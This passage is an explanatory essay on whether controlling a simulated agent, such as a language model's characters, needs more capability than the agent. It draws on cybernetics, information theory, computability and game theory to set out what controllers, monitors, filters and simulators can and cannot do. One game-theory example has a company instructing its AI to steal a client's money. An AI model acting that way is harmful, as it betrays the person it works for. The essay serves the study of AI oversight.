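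Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are training on a task harder than being a human. Critics in the comments object that this comparison is unclear unless one specifies how well each task has to be done, since predicting text almost perfectly is harder than being a typical human but predicting it badly is not. Yudkowsky confirms that he meant the more modest claim that the task, like chess, leaves room for improvement beyond the human level.

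The hash example supports the modest claim, but it doesn't show that training will produce a model with the missing ability. A model that can't reverse the hash can assign equal probability to each of the 26 letters, for a loss of about 4.7 bits per letter. Training rewards any improvement on this loss, but it may not be able to find one. The argument also covers only part of current language model training, since developers use reinforcement learning as well.

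### Characters and the model that runs them

Another objection is that Yudkowsky's title describes what GPTs are, while his argument concerns only what they are trained to do. A reply to his post on LessWrong argues that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which is rightly called a simulator. The term "simulator" comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. If a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this, the text may contain characters who talk, plan and disagree.

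Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to people, who obey those laws. The same laws govern students who fail an exam and students who pass it, so one student's failure doesn't show that the laws rule out passing. Similarly, a poor answer from one character doesn't show that the model can't produce a better one when it plays another. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which is about training, while Janus describes what happens when the trained model runs.

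The clerk's mathematician is more capable than the clerk because the description of the brain already contained the ability. A language model has no such description, so it has to work out every word its characters say. Janus therefore treats the model's ability as an upper limit on its characters' ability. A character can't solve a problem that the model couldn't solve with the same tools and the same number of steps. But a character who reasons for 10,000 tokens may solve a problem that the model can't solve in one token.

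Characters can also appear more capable than they are. A novelist may spend a week on a remark that a detective makes in a second, and can choose the murderer before inventing the clues, just as the writer of the page with the hash started from the answer. A reader could test the detective's ability by supplying a new case, which the novelist would then have to solve.

The people who wrote the training text don't set the same upper limit. Suppose three people answer a series of yes-or-no questions, each is right two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that learned to give the majority answer to each question would be right about 74% of the time, more often than any of them.

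### Computers that simulate their own universe

A computer can even simulate the universe that contains it, as Wolpert (2024) proves in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. He divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. One universe can simulate another if, for any chosen moment, the first universe's computer can be prepared so that it eventually stores the second universe's complete state at that moment, however long this takes. Wolpert assumes that the universe follows a computable rule and contains a universal computer whose memory can always grow.

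This seems to require an infinite series of simulations, because the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. Wolpert avoids the problem with a theorem by Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can work with its own complete code without storing an endless series of copies. An instruction in English can do something similar:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

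Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction.

Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes later than the moment it simulates. Suppose that at noon its memory already held the complete state of the universe at noon. That state includes both the memory's contents and its surroundings, so the memory would have to hold a description longer than its own contents.

In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer records the initial state of its surroundings and then does nothing but count until noon. Afterwards, it calculates the state of its surroundings at noon and adds its own state at that time, which is easy to work out because it was only counting. Its memory now matches the state of the whole universe at noon. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, and describes another version in which the computer works continuously and produces one past state after another.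 In both versions, the computer simulates its universe without predicting it, because it produces each complete state only after that state has occurred.

These results also show that the ability to simulate doesn't rank universes by power, since two universes may each be able to simulate the other. Some earlier writers argued that a simulated world must have less computing power than the one running it, so a chain of nested simulations must end somewhere. Wolpert rejects this because a universe that simulates itself contains the same universe at every level. He is right if power means what a world can eventually compute. But each level lags behind the one above it, so at any given moment the deeper levels have computed less.

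The real universe may not meet Wolpert's conditions. He acknowledges that cosmology could rule out a computer whose memory can always grow, and he leaves open whether the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state forbids self-simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from the energy that information requires that we could almost certainly not be living in a simulation. Bostrom's much lower estimate of the resources needed leaves out most of the physical detail that such a simulation would have to calculate.

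## Whether controlling a simulated agent takes greater capability

Running a simulated agent is different from controlling it. A clerk who simulates a mathematician's brain on paper can change any number on any sheet, but doesn't know which change would make the mathematician abandon a proof. Control seems to take the greater capability, because a controller has to anticipate what the agent will do, and anyone who could anticipate a chess grandmaster's every move could play as well as the grandmaster.

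How much capability a controller needs depends on which features of the agent's behaviour it has to control. The argument is right about the moves in a game, but someone who can't predict any of them can still end the game by packing up the board. Several theorems on regulation give the requirements.

### Enough responses

In the 1950s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees it and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In this example, a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C:

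| Weather | Heater on | Do nothing | Roof open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Hot | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

With all three responses, the gardener can always get 20 °C. If the roof is stuck shut, the temperature in hot weather is at least 30 °C, so the gardener can no longer keep it the same in all weathers. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 6 responses to 60 disturbances, a regulator can then reduce the number of different outcomes to no fewer than 10.

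Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the law as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where $V(E)$, $V(D)$ and $V(R)$ are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. They are logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. $K$ stands for buffering, such as thick greenhouse walls that keep out some of the weather without anyone responding to it. People often leave out $K$ and conclude that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version, using the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment.

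Dewhurst (1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" in *The Status of Requisite Variety*. That is fair, because the law follows by simple counting from a condition that many real responses don't meet. For example, switching off a chess computer has the same result whatever the position and however well the computer plays, so one response deals with every disturbance. But the switch controls only whether the computer plays. Making it lose by exactly one pawn would take a different response to almost everything it might do.

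### Enough information

The gardener also has to know what the weather is. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, work out how much such knowledge can help. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which is 3 bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of eight states. Their main result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

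Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that a controller can reduce the system's entropy without observing it, $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction it can achieve by observing first, and $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the controller $C$ has learned about the system $X$. Each bit the controller learns lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing.

Suppose a dial is equally likely to point to any of eight positions, and a controller can turn it by any number of positions but can't see it. Turning the dial blindly leaves all eight positions equally likely. A sensor that reports only which half the dial is in provides one bit. With that bit, the controller can turn the dial four positions whenever it is in the right half, so it always ends up in the left half. That leaves four possible positions, or 2 bits of uncertainty. To make the dial always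 point to zero, the controller needs all 3 bits of information about its position.

A spring that pulls the dial to zero from any position would need no information. Touchette and Lloyd show that the same is true of any action that brings different states together. A power switch is such an action. Chaotic systems are at the other extreme. If every available action doubles the uncertainty at each step, the controller has to learn at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

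Control also depends on when the information arrives. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat when the blood cools, but it can respond only after the blood has cooled. If icy air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood is affected, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. An ordinary thermostat can respond only after the room's temperature has changed, but with one sensor and two responses it can still keep the room near 20 degrees, however clever the people who open the windows are.

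Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a thermostat that keeps a room steadily at 350 °F (177 °C) counts as a good regulator by this measure. Touchette and Lloyd claim only that control requires limiting entropy. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broad class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

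### Whether a good regulator must be a model

If a controller had to contain a full model of the agent it controls, it might have to be at least as complex as the agent. Conant and Ashby claim in their title that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, but by a model they mean only that the regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system. They prove that this is true of the simplest optimal regulator, where a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes, it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it wouldn't be optimal. An optimal regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest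 one doesn't.

The gardener who turns on the heater in frost and opens the roof in hot weather is a model of the weather in this sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the definition also covers a regulator that responds to every state in the same way. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) likewise argues that the definition is far too permissive to show that internal models are necessary.

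Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes this assumption, but a more substantial result needs a stricter notion of a model. Wentworth arrives at a stricter notion by requiring the regulator to store information for later use. Suppose a night nurse examines a patient and leaves a note for the day nurse, who will have to make a decision about the patient's care. If the only possible decision is whether to give a painkiller, the note can be one word. If the day nurse might face any decision that depends on the patient's illness, the note has to give the probability of every possible illness.

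Wentworth proves that a regulator must store the equivalent of such a list of probabilities under four conditions:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in at least two stages, and it has to remember the earlier part.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as possible.
- The later information can present it with many different decisions. For any two different lists of probabilities, at least one of these decisions must have a different best answer.

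The theorem therefore applies to regulators with many possible tasks. A thermostat always has the same task and has nothing to remember.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but use a weaker sense of "model". They call a regulator good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that it and its environment never leave once in it. An observer can then always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the regulator updates as new inputs arrive. But these beliefs may be as trivial as "anything could be happening", and another observer might attribute different ones.

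### What a general agent has to know

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose an agent's environment contains a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. An experimenter has the agent press a red or blue button and then try the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best by pressing the button that is more likely to bring success. A capable agent presses blue if $k$ is 10 and red if $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is near 30, so the experimenter can infer from its choices roughly how often the door opens.

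By asking similar questions about every action in every state, an experimenter can work out the rules of the whole environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The error in each probability is then at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

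where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points if $n$ is 101, and 0.7 points if $n$ is 10,001. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were accurate even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

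*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, provided their success rate is always more than half the best possible. It also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't act at random. For example, an ideal agent would rather bet on the door opening at the next attempt than on four failures in a row, but would rather bet on three failures in a row than on the door opening. These two choices alone put the door's chance of opening between about 28% and 32%.

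If the environment is another agent, its rules include how that agent reacts to everything the controller does. A controller that can steer the agent through any long sequence of outcomes must therefore have, in effect, an accurate model of the agent's reactions. This is the best argument that a controller must match what it controls, but it applies only to very general control. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Its choices may show which action is more likely to work, but they put no limits on any single probability.

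Even a general controller's model can leave out much of the system. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, observes that partial knowledge can be complete in itself. Someone who knows only whether two whole numbers are odd or even can always tell whether their product is odd or even, without being able to multiply them. But the simplification has to suit the system. Someone who knows only whether each number's last digit is below 5 can't always tell whether the product's last digit is below 5, since 2 × 2 = 4 but 3 × 3 = 9.

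A controller therefore needs enough responses and information for the features it has to control, but it doesn't have to be more intelligent than the agent overall. A car park attendant with a barrier can keep out a physicist's car without knowing any physics, but can't use the barrier to make the physicist work on a particular problem.

### What a simulator can do by position

A simulator has several powers over the agent it runs that don't depend on intelligence. It can pause the agent, copy it, reset it to an earlier state and read every number in its memory. Pausing gives a slow simulator as much time as it needs between the agent's actions. Resetting brings the agent to a chosen earlier state from any other. The simulator also doesn't have to build a model of the agent, because the simulation is already an accurate one.

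A simulator can combine these powers to control an agent by trial and error. It makes many copies, changes something different in each, runs them all, and then changes the original in the way that worked. If neither the agent nor its surroundings involve chance, the original will do what the successful copy did. When one change in a thousand works, the simulator needs about a thousand runs, each taking as much computation as running the agent. If the change has to set 60 particular bits correctly, blind search takes about a billion billion runs.

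Trial and error also requires the simulator to recognise success. Suppose the clerk wants the mathematician to raise her left hand. The signals to her arm muscles are among the numbers on the paper, and anyone who knows which numbers those are can check them. If the clerk wants her to find a correct proof, someone must be able to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, so the clerk may be able to get a proof he could not have written. But to tell whether advice about a rare disease is good, he needs medical knowledge, an expert he can trust, or a patient to try it on.

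Complete access to the agent's memory doesn't solve this problem. The clerk has a number for each of the $10^{14}$ connections in the mathematician's brain, but no way to translate those numbers into beliefs and plans. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, he has information only if he can use what he reads to choose an action.

### Rice's theorem

Even a simulator that understood everything it read could not answer some questions about programs. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "fire". If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any given program ever finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs the original without showing its output, then prints "fire" if the original finishes. Checking the new program for "fire" would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

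The same argument proves Rice's theorem in general. For any other property the theorem covers, the proof replaces printing "fire" with a behaviour that determines whether the program has that property. The theorem applies to every checker that is itself a program, so making the checker more intelligent does not help.

But the theorem rules out only a test that works for all programs and for unlimited time. A simulator can find out whether a program prints "fire" in its first billion steps by running it for a billion steps. It can also restrict itself to designs that are easy to check. For example, a program with 20 bits of memory and no input has about a million possible states, so after about a million steps it must have started repeating itself, and everything it will ever print has already appeared. A program with 100 bits of memory must also repeat itself eventually, but that may take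 about $10^{30}$ steps.

A controller can also impose a property without testing for it. A filter that deletes the word "fire" from a program's output works on every program, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict. A timer can stop any program after an hour, although no general test can determine whether the program would have stopped by itself. However, simple filters work only for simple features, and a filter for bad medical advice would have to recognise such advice.

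### Two predictors that predict each other

A simulator and its agent might each try to predict the other, but David Wolpert proved in 2008 that they can't both fully succeed. His theorem is about "inference devices", which can observe, remember or calculate in any way before they answer a yes-or-no question.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have such a device, and each can ask any question regardless of what the other asks. Ann asks her device whether Bob's will answer yes, and Bob asks his whether Ann's will answer no. If Ann's device correctly answers yes, then Bob's also answers yes, which is wrong because Ann's didn't answer no. If Ann's device correctly answers no, then Bob's also answers no, which is wrong because Ann's did answer no. So at most one of the devices can always be right about the other.

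The proof assumes nothing about the devices' speed, memory or intelligence, so it still holds if both devices are improved. If a simulator can correctly answer every question about its agent, the agent can't do the same for the simulator. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two can predict the other, and possibly neither can. The simulator's advantage comes from being able to pause the agent and read its state, which it could do even if the agent were far more intelligent.

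### When simulating another player pays

Even a simulator that can predict an agent perfectly may not benefit from doing so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do. The paper assumes that the simulation is always right and that the simulated player can't react to being simulated.

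In their main example, Alice has \$100,000 and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a \$50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could instruct the AI to take all \$150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would cheat too often for Alice to risk it, so she declines and neither gains anything.

Suppose Alice can pay \$7,000 to simulate the AI first. If she always did so, Bobble would never cheat, so she could save the \$7,000 by trusting it blindly, but if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would always cheat. The two can settle on a pattern in which Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and neither gains by changing strategy. On average, Alice gains \$16,250 and Bobble gains \$25,000. Walking away also remains stable, since Alice has no reason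 to pay for a simulation if she expects Bobble to cheat.

A cheaper simulation makes Bobble cheat less but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. At \$1,000, she still simulates five times in six, and Bobble cheats only 1% of the time. Above \$20,000, simulating isn't worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can make both players better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

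In other games, simulation does harm. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in guessing a secret number for money, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the earnings with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password with little computation and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business, and both would miss out on the profits.

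The ability to simulate can even give the simulated player more influence. In another of their games, Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right:

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes up** | Ann 0, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 2 |
| **Ann goes down** | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Whatever Ann does, Bob earns more by going left. If she can't simulate him, she expects him to go left and goes down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If Bob knows that Ann will simulate him, he can go right, because her best reply is then to go up. He uses her perfect prediction to control what she does, so he gets 2 and she gets 1, even if the simulation is free.
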